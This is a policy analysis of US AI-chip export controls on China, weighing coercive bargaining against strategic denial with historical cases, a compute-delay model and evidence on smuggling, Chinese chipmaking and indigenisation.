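Respondents facing a stronger China were more willing to give in, so power helped China on balance. Cebul and colleagues point out that the typical respondent saw only an even chance that China would carry out its threat, which left room for *p* to rise. They suggest that where a threat is already highly credible, more power might mainly make the assurance less believable. The experiment did not test this, but it follows from the compliance condition, and highly credible threats are the relevant case for controls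 already in force.

The respondents were members of the public reacting to a military threat in an invented crisis, and governments may reason differently about chip export controls. But respondents who more closely resembled policymakers gave similar answers. The study is better evidence for the direction of these effects than for their size.

### The assurance dilemma

Pauly argues more broadly that the steps a sender takes to make its threat more believable tend to make its assurance less believable, a problem he calls the assurance dilemma. Relative power is one source of the problem, but a sender's political choices also matter.

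Suppose a legislature writes sanctions into law at the president's request. The target now has less hope of waiting them out, so *p* rises from 0.7 to 0.95. But the president can no longer lift them alone, so *r* rises from 0.1 to 0.6. With these invented numbers and *L* at 100, the ceiling falls from 60 to 35, which leaves the sender in a weaker bargaining position even though its threat is stronger.

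Pauly gives several reasons why a target might expect punishment even after complying. The sender may be insincere and want a pretext for war. It may have attached the same penalty to several demands, so that meeting one brings no relief. Allies or legislators it recruited to increase the pressure may insist on keeping it up. The concession may reveal something that makes the sender angrier or more ambitious. The last three can make coercion fail even when the sender intends to keep its word.

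Pauly examined whether such fears affected real decisions by studying what leaders in South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran believed about threats and relief when they decided whether to give up nuclear work. He used internal government records for South Africa and Iraq, including recordings of Saddam Hussein's meetings, but had to rely more on the recollections of officials, many of them American, for Libya and Iran.

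After a 1977 crisis over a nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert, the United States pressed South Africa to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which would have required it to forgo nuclear weapons. South African officials took the threat of sanctions seriously. But they also faced demands to end apartheid, and they expected to be sanctioned over it whatever they did about the bomb. Andre Buys, who later led a working group on nuclear strategy, explained, "If I have to take the punishment, I at least want to be guilty." South Africa went on to build six weapons.

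President Reagan tried to treat the nuclear issue separately, but in 1986 Congress overrode his veto of a sanctions bill that combined the two demands. F. W. de Klerk's government eventually conceded on both. The case is better evidence of why South Africa refused in the 1970s and 1980s than of why it finally disarmed. Pauly acknowledges that white leaders did not want to leave nuclear weapons to a Black-majority government, and that the collapse of the Soviet Union had made the country safer.

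After the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq destroyed its banned weapons programmes but tried to hide how far they had gone. It generally admitted only what it thought inspectors already knew. In August 1995 Hussein Kamil, a senior official with detailed knowledge of the programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq then handed over far more material, some of it about work the inspectors had not suspected. The disclosures made Western governments more distrustful, as Iraqi officials had feared.

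In March 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its obligations on weapons of mass destruction. In the formula, this meant that *r* equalled *p*. Saddam told his advisers that Iraq could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them, and in August 1998 Iraq stopped cooperating. By then Washington also openly wanted a new government in Baghdad, which no ruler could be expected to accept. Iraq's refusal therefore reflected both the size of the demand and the lack of assurance that compliance would end the sanctions.

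**Libya.** Muammar Qaddafi feared that the United States would disarm him and then overthrow him. In the late 1990s Washington stopped demanding regime change, and the parties dealt with the 1988 Lockerbie airliner bombing separately from Libya's weapons. Secret talks on the weapons began in 2003, and the American and British governments kept Israel and hardline American officials out of them. In October the two governments seized centrifuge parts bound for Libya and told Qaddafi's government privately. This showed the Libyans that admitting to the weapons work would reveal little that the two governments didn't already know.

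American troops captured Saddam Hussein in December 2003, when Libya's disarmament agreement was almost complete. Qaddafi then hesitated and asked for further assurances, although the capture should have hurried him along if threats alone produced concessions. Prime Minister Tony Blair gave the assurances by telephone, and Libya announced its disarmament on 19 December. Eight years later, American and British aircraft helped rebels topple Qaddafi. According to Pauly, President Obama's senior advisers barely discussed the 2003 bargain before they decided to intervene.

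By 2013, the United States had spent more than three decades adding sanctions on Iran over its nuclear work, missiles, support for terrorism and human rights abuses. The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal had to separate the nuclear sanctions from the others before they could lift any. For example, Washington had sanctioned Iran's central bank officially for money laundering, but largely because of the nuclear programme. The deal kept the money-laundering designation but unfroze the bank's foreign assets and reconnected it to SWIFT. A new UN resolution ended the nuclear sanctions and kept restrictions on missiles. The deal also barred its parties from reimposing the same sanctions on other grounds. In return, Iran agreed to remove two-thirds of its centrifuges, ship out nearly all its enriched uranium and accept intrusive inspections.

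President Trump left the deal in 2018 and reimposed the sanctions. Iran's oil exports had fallen to just over a million barrels a day before it made its earlier concessions. In 2020 they fell below half a million, but Iran expanded its nuclear work instead of making concessions. Trump had also made more demands, so *c* had risen along with *r*.

The talks that the Biden administration opened in 2021 come closer to isolating *r*, because the United States was offering to return to the original deal. By the sixth round, negotiators had reportedly settled most questions about inspections and sanctions relief. Iran still wanted a guarantee that no future U.S. president would leave the deal again, and American officials said that no democracy could give one. The talks broke off that June, shortly before a more conservative president took office in Iran.

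### What makes relief from chip controls hard to believe

If Washington offered to relax its chip controls in return for a Chinese concession, Beijing would have several reasons to estimate that *r* is high, whatever the president intended.

The legal justification for the controls makes a promise to lift them harder to believe. BIS has defended the controls by pointing to Chinese military uses of advanced computing. A concession on tariffs or rare earths would leave those uses unchanged, and the justification has no end date, so a later official could restore the controls for the same reason BIS first gave.

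Congress could also undo a bargain. *Strengthening the Economic Arsenal* (Rosenberg and Tama 2019) notes that Obama could not offer Iran or Cuba complete relief because Congress would not repeal the sanctions laws. That limited what the two governments were willing to concede. BIS, however, created most chip controls by regulation and can relax them without a vote in Congress. The danger for Beijing is that Congress might respond to a bargain by writing the controls into law, much as it overrode Reagan's policy on South Africa.

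If the executive branch can lift controls alone, it can also reimpose them alone. The short-lived licence requirement on chip-design software in 2025 showed that controls can end quickly, but the government could impose a new one just as quickly. A change of administration makes reversal more likely. Trump reimposed sanctions on Iran and Cuba that Obama had lifted, and Rosenberg and Tama argue that this made American promises to other countries less credible too. They also report that the US Treasury removed 450 people and organisations from its sanctions lists in 2014, 388 in 2017 and only 52 in 2018. These counts are a crude measure, but a foreign government could reasonably conclude from them that getting off an American list had become harder.

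Washington also has many complaints about China, including military modernisation, human rights abuses, sales to Russia and restrictions on rare earths. If it uses the same chip controls to press Beijing on all of them, Beijing is in South Africa's position, because settling one complaint would still leave Washington the others as reasons to keep the controls.

Changing thresholds also make a promise to lift the controls harder to believe. When BIS changed its performance measure to catch Nvidia's redesigned chips, it broke no promise to China, but it gave Beijing little reason to think that a limit agreed today would still apply in two years. Even a fixed limit becomes more restrictive over time, because the best chips improve while the permitted ones stay the same. An agreement that allowed China to buy one particular model would lose much of its value when the next generation appeared.

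Finally, China may get few chips even if the United States agrees to relax the controls. Licence reviews can last for months, and an official who disliked the bargain could delay shipments without formally breaking it. Rosenberg and Tama describe a related problem in Iran and Cuba, where foreign companies were slow to invest after Obama lifted sanctions. American chip companies are more eager to sell to China than banks were to enter Iran. But a Chinese data-centre operator that expects another cutoff may keep buying domestic chips, which makes the relief worth less to it than a secure supply would be.

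### The sender's fear of being cheated

The sender, meanwhile, worries that the target will go back on its concessions after the controls are lifted. Washington cannot recall chips that have reached a buyer or take back what engineers have learned about how a machine works, while many concessions are easier to reverse. If Beijing agreed to license rare-earth exports in return for GPUs, it could stop issuing the licences after the GPUs had arrived.

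The sender must also expect to gain from the bargain. Let *V* be the value to the sender of a lasting concession, *q* the chance that the concession lasts, and *S* the harm the sender expects from the chips it releases. The sender gains only if *qV* is greater than *S*. If *V* is 100 and *S* is 40, a sender that puts *q* at 0.3 would refuse, because *qV* is only 30, even if the target fully intended to keep its word. This simple version exaggerates the risk by treating a concession that collapses as worthless, when even a few months of rare-earth supply would be useful.

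Some goods and services in the chip trade are easier to take back than others. A GPU becomes less competitive with age, and a complex chipmaking machine needs parts and servicing that its supplier can withhold. Rented computing power is the easiest to take back, because the owner of a data centre can end a customer's access at once, and know-how is the hardest. A sender worried about being cheated would rather rent than sell, and would rather sell finished chips than the equipment to make them. The target has the opposite preferences, because anything the sender can switch off gives the target little protection against another cutoff.

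A 2023 deal between the United States and Iran shows how protecting one side can expose the other. Pauly recounts that the United States agreed to unfreeze $6 billion of Iranian oil revenue in return for five American detainees. Qatar was to hold the money and oversee its use. Iran released the prisoners in September, but Hamas, which Iran supports, attacked Israel before Iran had used any of the money. The United States then pressed Qatar to freeze the funds again. Having Qatar hold the money protected the United States, but Iran had already given up the prisoners.

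### Remedies

The two sides can exchange concessions in stages, with each stage depending on the last. Under the interim nuclear deal of November 2013, Iran limited its enrichment and stopped installing new centrifuges in return for access to $7 billion of frozen assets over several months. The larger deal followed in 2015.

Dividing a bargain into ten equal parts helps only if it lowers *r*, because the ceiling on each concession shrinks in the same proportion as the concession. Staging can lower *r* because a sender that takes the first concession and withholds the first relief loses the other nine concessions, so it has more reason to keep its word. Washington could, for example, release a quarterly quota of GPUs for as long as China's concession continued, which would also limit Washington's losses if China cheated. Staging works less well for a machine that is useful only when complete,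 or for knowledge that the target needs to acquire only once. It also gives little protection after the final step, when neither side has anything more to gain from the other's trust.

A law can make a promise of relief more believable by setting the terms in advance. The 1986 law on South Africa prevented Reagan from offering sanctions relief in return for nuclear concessions alone, but it also listed the broader conditions for lifting the sanctions. De Klerk's government met the remaining conditions by June 1991. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 10 July, and President George H. W. Bush lifted the sanctions the same day.

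The Iran deal had weaker legal protection. Congress passed a review law in May 2015 that gave it a limited time to disapprove the agreement. If Congress did not disapprove it in that time, Obama could waive many of the sanctions, and he could veto a resolution of disapproval. This reduced the risk that Congress would block the deal, but it did not bind the next president.

Pauly also recommends sunset clauses, under which sanctions expire on a fixed date, so that no politician has to vote for what looks like a reward to an adversary. But a simple expiry date lowers *p* as well as *r*, since a target that refuses to comply can also wait for the sanctions to expire. For coercion, the clause would have to make renewal depend on the target's conduct. A chip control might lapse after two years unless the government certified that China was still doing some specified thing. Even then, a later Congress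 could change the law, and a president who wanted to keep the control could probably find grounds to certify.

The Libyan and Iranian negotiations both made progress after the parties separated issues and matched particular penalties to narrow demands. BIS could do something similar with the Entity List by telling a company exactly what it would have to change to be removed. Rosenberg and Tama recommend a clear and credible path off the list for every organisation under financial sanctions, and ZTE's settlements set out this kind of path.

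This would be harder to apply to controls on China as a whole, because GPUs have so many uses that a limit on them does not correspond to any single complaint. Washington could still reserve some controls for bargaining, such as particular listings or the limits on older chips, and say plainly that the rest were not negotiable. It would then get smaller concessions because it would be offering less of *L*.

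Partner states can help deter the state imposing controls from breaking its promise to lift them. Iran negotiated its nuclear deal with six powers, and American officials recalled that Iran expected the other five to restrain the United States or leave it isolated. When the United States withdrew in 2018, the other five stayed in the deal. But Washington threatened to penalise foreign firms that traded with Iran, and objections from those firms' governments made little practical difference.

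The foreign direct product rule gives Washington a comparable reach over chips. A promise from Tokyo or Seoul to keep supplying China would be worth little if Washington could forbid the sale. Allies can also block relief, since Washington cannot deliver Dutch lithography machines to China if the Dutch government refuses to license them. Allied participation would lower *r* only if the allies agreed to the relief beforehand and the United States made a binding commitment not to overrule them.

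A sender can also show restraint by building a record of leaving compliant targets alone. The survey experiment suggests that this helps without weakening threats. Unlike the other remedies, it needs no agreement with the target. But this record takes years to establish, and a single administration can damage it.

### Concessions without firm assurances

One objection is that targets sometimes concede without much assurance. Iran scaled back its work on nuclear weapons in 2003, after the United States had invaded Iraq and before anyone had tried to reassure Tehran. Pauly admits that the assurance dilemma fails to explain this case. He also counts at least some concession in 15 of 21 attempts to coerce states over their nuclear programmes, although he includes partial and temporary ones. So many concessions are surprising if American promises are so hard to believe.

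The compliance condition can hold without firm assurances, however. *r* must be lower than *p* by enough to justify the concession, but if *L* is very large, a small difference is enough. A government that fears invasion may take what Pauly calls a concession gamble, and it may also choose a concession with a low *c*. In 2003 Iran stopped parts of its weapons work but continued some research in secret or under civilian cover, so it could resume if the gamble failed. It then tentatively sought assurances.

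This reply could become circular if analysts took every concession as proof that the target felt assured. Pauly reduces that risk by looking for what leaders said about relief before they decided. The evidence is strongest for South Africa and Iraq, where records show officials explaining that they refused because they expected the punishment to continue. It is weaker for Iran in 2003, where the concession was secret and incomplete, which is consistent with the gamble but does not prove that Iran's leaders reasoned this way.

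The exception is also of limited use to a state that uses chip controls to bargain. A shortage of GPUs slows companies and weapons programmes, but it does not pose the threat of overthrow that the invasion of Iraq seemed to pose to neighbouring governments. With a smaller *L*, the sender is less able to use fear to make up for a doubtful promise.

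## How denial works without a bargain, and what it has achieved

Strategic denial doesn't require the sender to promise to lift the controls, because the sender isn't seeking a concession from the target. The controls only have to keep the input scarce or expensive for the target long enough to have a strategic effect.

According to CNAS, American officials do not expect export controls to make Beijing less aggressive in its region, so being able to lift the controls matters much less than it does for sanctions. In 12 of the 20 cases CNAS reviewed, Washington did not link relief to the target's behaviour. CNAS counts only one of the 12 as a success, the controls on China's AI and chip industries, which it judges by whether they cause delay. Three of the others also tried to deny technology, and CNAS calls one a failure and the other two mixed. In the failed case, Western chips kept turning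 up in Russian weapons in Ukraine, because ordinary microelectronics pass through too many distributors for anyone to track.

Denial succeeds if the rival ends up weaker than it would otherwise have been. China can advance quickly under a successful policy if it would have advanced faster with free access to foreign chips. It could also fall behind for reasons unrelated to the policy. Nobody can observe how China would have done without the controls, which makes it easy for supporters to claim success and for critics to treat every new Chinese chip as proof of failure.

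Denial harms the rival by raising its costs and slowing it down. An expert quoted in *Hard Then, Harder Now* estimated that a Chinese firm could need 3,000 or more H800s, GPUs that Nvidia made for China, to match an American firm's 1,000 H100s. A rich buyer may be willing to pay for the extra chips and electricity, and it loses time only when it cannot get enough chips at a price it will pay.

### How a shortfall becomes a delay

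Suppose the leader's computing power grows by a factor *g* every year, and the rival has 1/*k* as much as the leader. The rival then has what the leader had *T* years ago, where

*T* = ln *k* / ln *g*

If computing power grows threefold a year and the rival has one fifth of the leader's supply, *T* is ln 5 / ln 3, or about 1.5 years.

The research group Epoch AI has published two growth rates that could be used in this formula. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) estimates that the world's total capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If sales keep growing at that rate, growth in the total will eventually slow to match. A rival with one fifth of the leader's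 supply is 16 months behind at the faster rate and 21 months behind at the slower one. The delay is longer at the slower rate because the leader took longer to grow from the rival's level to its own.

The controls may cause only part of this gap. Suppose China would have had half the American supply even with free access, perhaps because American companies invest more. The controls would then account for the drop from one half to one fifth, a delay of ln 2.5 / ln 3 years, or ten months. The other seven or eight months of the gap would exist without the controls.

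The delay stays the same if both supplies grow at the same rate. If the leader's supply triples every year while the rival's doubles, the delay lengthens by more than four months a year. If the leader's supply triples while the rival's quadruples, a rival that starts with one fifth of the leader's supply catches up in less than six years.

Fixed limits on chip performance tend to widen the gap in computing power between the country imposing them and its target. *The Burn and the Choke* (Camba, 2026) argues that each new generation of chips renews the force of the controls. But smuggling, rented computing power and domestic production narrow the gap.

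Better software can shorten the delay even if the hardware gap stays the same. Suppose hardware grows threefold each year, and software improvements available to both sides also triple what each chip can do each year. The rival's systems are then only ln 5 / ln 9 years, or about nine months, behind the leader's, although the rival still has one fifth as many chips. If only the rival has the better software, its shortfall in effective computing power also shrinks.

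By these calculations, the rival stays behind the leader while the ratio holds, but it reaches each of the leader's levels a year or two later. Controls could in principle keep a rival out of first place for as long as they last, but they cannot "permanently" deny it a particular capability unless its supply stops growing. The controls no longer cause any delay once a domestic substitute is as good and as plentiful as the import.

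Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chips are not a permanent chokepoint. It cites smuggling, more efficient algorithms, and the growing importance of deploying AI widely, which does not always require the largest model. The argument about algorithms is weaker than it looks, because American developers can use most of the same techniques. Wide deployment also requires many chips, even if each model is small. Still, the formula uses computing power to measure what a country can do with AI, and Chatham House is right that the two can differ.

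### When a year or two is worth having

The value of a short delay depends largely on how the leader uses it. The benefit can last if the leader does something that the rival cannot undo by catching up. For example, the first country with an AI model good at finding software flaws could repair its own networks before a hostile government had a similar model.

The largest disagreement concerns recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to help build better AI. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, describes two camps. Anthropic, a leading American AI developer, and many advocates of strict controls believe that the United States has limited time to use its advantage in computing power. If the first country to have models that build their successors without human help would gain a decisive lead, a delay of a few months at the right moment could matter more than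 years of delay at another time. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which sells the chips, and others expect self-improvement to be another step in normal AI development. They also argue that tighter controls would push China towards self-reliance.

The advocates of strict controls also want delay for a reason that does not depend on the United States winning a race. Rhodium Group explains that if the most advanced AI is dangerous enough that its developers ought to slow down, the United States can risk slowing down only if China does too. On this view, denial gives developers more time to make AI safe.

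Delay achieves less where an older capability is good enough. The Soviet Union trailed the West in technology from the 1970s but was still a dangerous military opponent. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, China's state-run Academy of Engineering Physics obtained advanced Intel and Nvidia chips despite being on an American blacklist, and some of them were on sale on the shopping site Taobao. The Chinese military has used such chips for modelling related to nuclear weapons. A shortage of chips for the largest AI models would not necessarily stop this work, which can be done with far fewer.

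The sender's own firms also lose sales. The Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, estimates that China provides nearly a third of the industry's revenue. Critics of the controls fear a "death spiral" in which American firms lose that income, spend less on research and then lose their technical lead. An early analysis cited by CNAS found that research spending at the affected firms had held up, largely because demand for AI chips had boomed elsewhere. In a weaker market, the firms might have found it harder to absorb the lost sales.

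### CoCom

The United States and its allies had practised denial for decades before the chip controls. CoCom, whose embargo Førland classifies as economic warfare, ran from 1949 to 1994. Its members were the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan, and they met regularly in Paris. But they never signed a treaty, because some governments did not want to draw attention to their discrimination against the Soviet bloc.

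The members agreed unanimously on lists of arms, nuclear goods and dual-use products, and each enforced the lists under its own law. A member that wanted to sell a listed item had to ask the others for an exception, and any of them could refuse. Governments therefore had a reason to veto the listing of goods their firms might later want to export. Washington often responded by controlling the unlisted goods on its own, and foreign firms could then take over the sales.

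In 1976 a Pentagon task force chaired by J. Fred Bucy examined which goods to control. The Bucy report recommended concentrating on the know-how needed to design and manufacture strategic goods, especially where it would allow revolutionary rather than gradual advances. This fits the delay calculation, because learning to make computers lets a country increase its supply every year, whereas importing a computer adds only one. Today's controls on chipmaking equipment follow the same logic.

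Bucy's group wanted to avoid controlling too many goods, but know-how that is useful for weapons has many other uses. The group also doubted that anyone could tell civilian users from military ones in the Soviet bloc, and it argued that even commercial computers would prepare Soviet society to exploit advanced technology. The Pentagon's list, based on the group's advice, covered 15 broad fields, including software, sensors and computer networking.

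The Soviet Union obtained a great deal of controlled technology anyway. The KGB, its main intelligence service, set up a directorate in 1963 to acquire Western equipment, and by the early 1980s it had about a thousand agents doing this around the world. In 1982 the CIA's deputy director said that Soviet intelligence had obtained about 75 percent of the country's militarily significant Western technology. CoCom's members also approved thousands of exceptions a year during the détente of the 1970s. Under one exception, an American company sold the Soviets machines for grinding precision ball bearings, which probably helped them guide their missiles more accurately.

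The most notorious breach came to light in 1987, after American analysts noticed that Soviet submarines had become much quieter. Toshiba of Japan and the Norwegian state-owned firm Kongsberg had sold the Soviets advanced milling machines, which a Leningrad shipyard used to make better propellers. Toshiba had refused earlier Soviet requests but changed its mind after learning that French firms were selling similar machines.

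Estimates of what CoCom achieved vary widely. Maurice Mountain, who directed the Pentagon's export control work, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. Using documents from a Soviet defector, the Pentagon later calculated that Soviet acquisitions had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. Both estimates came from the department that most wanted strict controls, and neither shows how far behind the Soviets would have been without CoCom. *Hard Then, Harder Now* treats Philip Hanson's study of Soviet technology as authoritative, and Hanson concluded only that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint.

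CoCom's effect is especially hard to judge because the Soviet economy had problems that would probably have kept the country behind the West anyway. Factory managers had to meet quotas, so trying a new process was risky and brought little reward. At one chemical plant, managers made the British exporters of its equipment rewrite an instruction to open a valve so that it specified how many hands to use and how many turns to make.

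The embargo also caused repeated quarrels among the allies. Under a 1951 American law, countries that broke CoCom's rules could lose aid, but no president ever used the law. When the Reagan administration extended its controls on Soviet pipeline equipment to companies in Europe, many European governments ordered the companies not to comply, and Washington eventually backed down. After the submarine scandal, Congress banned imports from Toshiba and Kongsberg but softened the ban because the Pentagon relied on their products.

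*Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) draws three lessons from this history: controls tend to spread to more goods, determined targets find ways round them, and enforcement divides allies. It attributes the spread to the overlap between civilian and military technology, to presidents who use controls in unrelated disputes, and to politicians who gain by calling their opponents soft. Lind and Mastanduno expect all three problems to be worse with China. Trade with the Soviet bloc was at most 10 percent of CoCom members' trade, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. No committee now decides for all the suppliers at once, and Chinese firms have stockpiled equipment in the months between the announcement of American controls and allied ones.

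Lind and Mastanduno also stress that Chinese firms are much better at learning from foreign technology than Soviet ones were. This makes China harder to hold back, but it also makes the withheld technology more valuable to China. Freer access would probably have helped Chinese firms far more than it would have helped the Soviet Union, which wasted much of the technology it obtained and so would have gained relatively little.

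### Computing power in China

The newest estimates show that China has much less AI computing power than the United States. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports an October 2026 Epoch AI study, which found that the United States had acquired 72 percent of the world's new AI computing power since 2022 and 78 percent in the first half of 2026. China had about 10 percent of the world's computing power but 18 percent of its AI chips, so its average chip was little more than half as powerful as the world average. Epoch attributed this partly to export controls.

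A ratio of 72 to 10 puts China about 20 months behind if computing power grows 3.3-fold a year, and about 26 months behind if it grows 2.5-fold. These figures are rough because the study relied mainly on customs records and on the fact that Taiwanese firms package nearly all advanced AI chips. That method works better for Nvidia's products than for chips made in China for Huawei, and it may count some smuggled chips as belonging to the countries they passed through.

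China is also short of very large data centres, which matter because the largest training runs need many chips working together. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that China had three of the top 60 in Epoch's July 2026 count, which included sites under construction. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier) estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The Huawei site uses the company's own Ascend chips, so China can build AI data centres without Nvidia, though so far on a smaller scale.

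The shortage has affected Chinese companies. Camba says Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Tencent postponed major training runs and had to buy thousands of extra processors to maintain their earlier performance. This is more direct evidence of delay than the national totals, although a company can postpone a project for several reasons at once.

### Chinese chips and the machines to make them

Many American politicians took the seven-nanometre processor in Huawei's 2023 phone as proof that the controls had failed. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, had made it with deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines, the generation before EUV. By 2025 SMIC had used the same kind of machine to make five-nanometre chips and was also producing a seven-nanometre Ascend AI chip. It had got further than the drafters of the controls intended, but TSMC was by then making three-nanometre chips. SMIC's yield,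 the share of its chips that work, was also much lower than TSMC's, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now*. A low yield makes each usable chip more expensive and limits how many a factory can supply.

Some production that appeared to be Chinese may also have depended on TSMC. According to reports in 2024, TSMC was still making chips for Huawei, possibly in violation of US controls, which TSMC denied. The US government responded by tightening the rules on how chip factories must check their customers.

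Chinese firms could also import high-bandwidth memory in very large volumes until late 2024. Those imports made domestic chip production easier than it will be if China has to make its own memory.

China has large plans for its own chips. Hart (2026), in *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*, reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, plans to install 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips at a new data centre in Inner Mongolia, and describes $532 billion of planned national investment over five years. DeepSeek's choice suggests that a leading developer now considers Huawei's chips good enough for large projects, though the plans do not show that China can make the chips on time.

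EUV lithography is the clearest case of a long delay. The Dutch government has barred ASML from exporting its EUV machines to China since the first Trump administration, which lobbied for the ban. A Chinese project involving Huawei and former ASML employees is trying to build a replacement. CNAS calls it optimistic to expect working chips from the project's prototypes by 2030, and expects China to take more than a decade in all to replace what it could have bought from ASML. ASML's machine depends on many specialised suppliers, some the only Western source of a component, so China has to reproduce much of that supply chain as well. The decade-long delay applies only to the machines, not to Chinese AI as a whole, because SMIC can make useful chips without them.

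### Smuggling and rented computing power

Camba cites a CNAS working paper that estimated smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced GPUs into China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000, or 6 to 10 percent of China's AI computing capacity. Camba considers this too little to make up for the shortage of advanced chips.

Later evidence suggests a larger smuggling trade. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares Chinese and Malaysian records for 2024 and 2025. China reported importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia, while Malaysia reported exporting only $0.6 billion to China. Smuggling would explain the difference, although official trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons.

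*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reported in December that Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power had reached China despite the restrictions. It found at least $11 billion of suspicious shipments in public trade statistics for 2026 alone. The customs category it used includes ordinary servers, which are legal to sell, but the goods that passed through Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, which according to the paper only AI servers could explain. Its total covers more routes than Juniewicz's, so the two figures do not by themselves show how fast smuggling has grown.

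BIS has few resources for stopping chip smuggling. One analyst cited by CNAS calculated that a single illegal shipment of AI chips was often worth more than twice the agency's annual enforcement budget. Smuggling is therefore probably better evidence of weak enforcement than of a basic flaw in denial. Still, a policy that works only with much better enforcement is less useful than one would expect from its legal text.

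Most Chinese companies could also legally rent American chips in foreign data centres until the rule of November 2026. Rhodium Group says the rule also requires licences for chip exports to five countries with a high risk of diversion, most of them in Southeast Asia. A few days later the Commerce Department added Megaspeed to the Entity List. The Singapore company was under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers.

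The first effects appeared within weeks. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips. If Chinese companies lose access to chips abroad, their total computing power could fall further behind even if the number of chips entering China does not fall.

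### Chinese AI models

Chinese models are closer to the leading American ones than the hardware gap suggests. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported on 27 November that they might fall behind by up to nine months, which is less than half of the 20 to 26 months that the difference in computing power implies.

Efficient software is one explanation. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) examined the code for Tencent's Hunyuan-Large, one of the best openly available models at the time. Tencent, a Chinese company, had trained it on Nvidia's H20, a chip that the controls then allowed. Its engineers divided the model into specialised parts, only some of which process a given piece of text, and used less precise numbers to save time and memory. They also spread the model across many GPUs that could exchange data directly. The H20 suited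 this approach because it had more memory than the H100, though it was slower.

Gupta and colleagues concluded that better software had made hardware controls unreliable. However, Tencent may still have gained from faster chips. American university laboratories already used similar methods because they lacked money, and a company with plenty of chips can use them too. As in the calculation with ninefold growth, software that spreads quickly can leave a rival's models only a short time behind the leader's, even if the rival has far fewer chips.

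The same question arose on a larger scale in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivalled the best American ones although it had reportedly been trained on fewer and weaker chips. Nvidia lost $600 billion in market value. DeepSeek had used powerful American chips, including some obtained through gaps in the rules, and may also have used distillation, training one model on the output of another. The release showed that a company with limited hardware could come close to the best models. Computing power remained unequal, and the American share of new capacity was even higher in the first half of 2026.

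Distillation would help explain why Chinese models lag less than Chinese hardware, because a developer that learns from an American model avoids some of the work that went into it. Smuggled and rented chips would also help explain this, because they give Chinese developers access to chips that China's official imports don't include. These explanations don't show that controls have no effect, but they do make the lag in models a poor measure of the lag in domestic hardware.

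### Whether controls speed up indigenisation

The most serious objection to denial is that it gives China a reason to replace foreign technology sooner. The Stimson Center bases this argument on the behaviour of Chinese customers. Chinese strategy papers were discussing dependence on foreign chips by 2009. In 2014 the government set up a national chip fund that raised about $20 billion, and added $32 billion in 2019. The early results were poor, partly because of corruption, but also because Chinese technology companies preferred better and cheaper foreign products. When the controls took that choice away, domestic suppliers of equipment and materials that had struggled to find buyers had large companies to work with.

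Besides paying for chipmaking tools, these customers help suppliers improve them by working with the suppliers and reporting faults. CNAS cites industry experts who worry that the controls have given Chinese suppliers many more chances to learn this way. It also mentions anecdotal reports of a surge in new Chinese firms making tools and design software.

Supporters of the controls reply that Beijing was already committed to replacing foreign chips. Made in China 2025, an industrial plan that predates the controls, aimed at dominance in several critical technologies, and the state had spent heavily on its chip industry for years. When Washington later eased its controls on some AI chips, Beijing kept restricting the use of foreign technology. The supporters conclude that selling China more chips would not have persuaded it to stay dependent.

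The two sides are partly talking about different people. The government was committed to domestic chips before 2022, but many companies were not, and the Stimson Center's history supports both statements. Its claim that the controls led Beijing to crack down on corruption in the chip industry is weaker, because the investigations it describes took place in the summer of 2022, before the October controls. The earlier restrictions on Huawei and SMIC might have prompted them.

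Denial could still succeed even if it sped up indigenisation. Without controls, China could have bought the best foreign chips while its own industry developed, whereas controls leave it short of computing power until domestic supply catches up. Denial makes China stronger on balance only if the domestic industry eventually gives it more computing power than imports and a slower programme would have, and if that later gain outweighs the earlier shortage.

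Rhodium Group projects the American advantage over China under two scenarios. In one, Washington allows Chinese firms to rent computing power from large American cloud companies. In the other, it enforces strict limits on remote access, stops smuggling and withdraws the licences for Nvidia's H200. Each scenario has two versions, depending on how well China expands its own chip production. The last column of the table below converts the advantage into a delay, assuming threefold annual growth.

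| US policy | Chinese chip production | US advantage in 2030 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | Expands successfully | 3 times | 1.0 years |
| Looser | Expands slowly | 5 times | 1.5 years |
| Stricter | Expands successfully | 5 times | 1.5 years |
| Stricter | Expands slowly | 17 times | 2.6 years |

If Chinese production does not depend on American policy, stricter controls increase the American advantage in both cases, from 3 to 5 times or from 5 to 17. If stricter controls cause Chinese production to succeed, the comparison is between the second and third rows, and stricter controls bring no gain by 2030. The United States would still have had a larger lead in the meantime. Rhodium Group projects a twelvefold advantage in 2027 under the stricter policy and a sevenfold advantage under the looser one. Someone who expects the next two years of AI development to be decisive could therefore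 fully accept the indigenisation objection and still favour strict controls.

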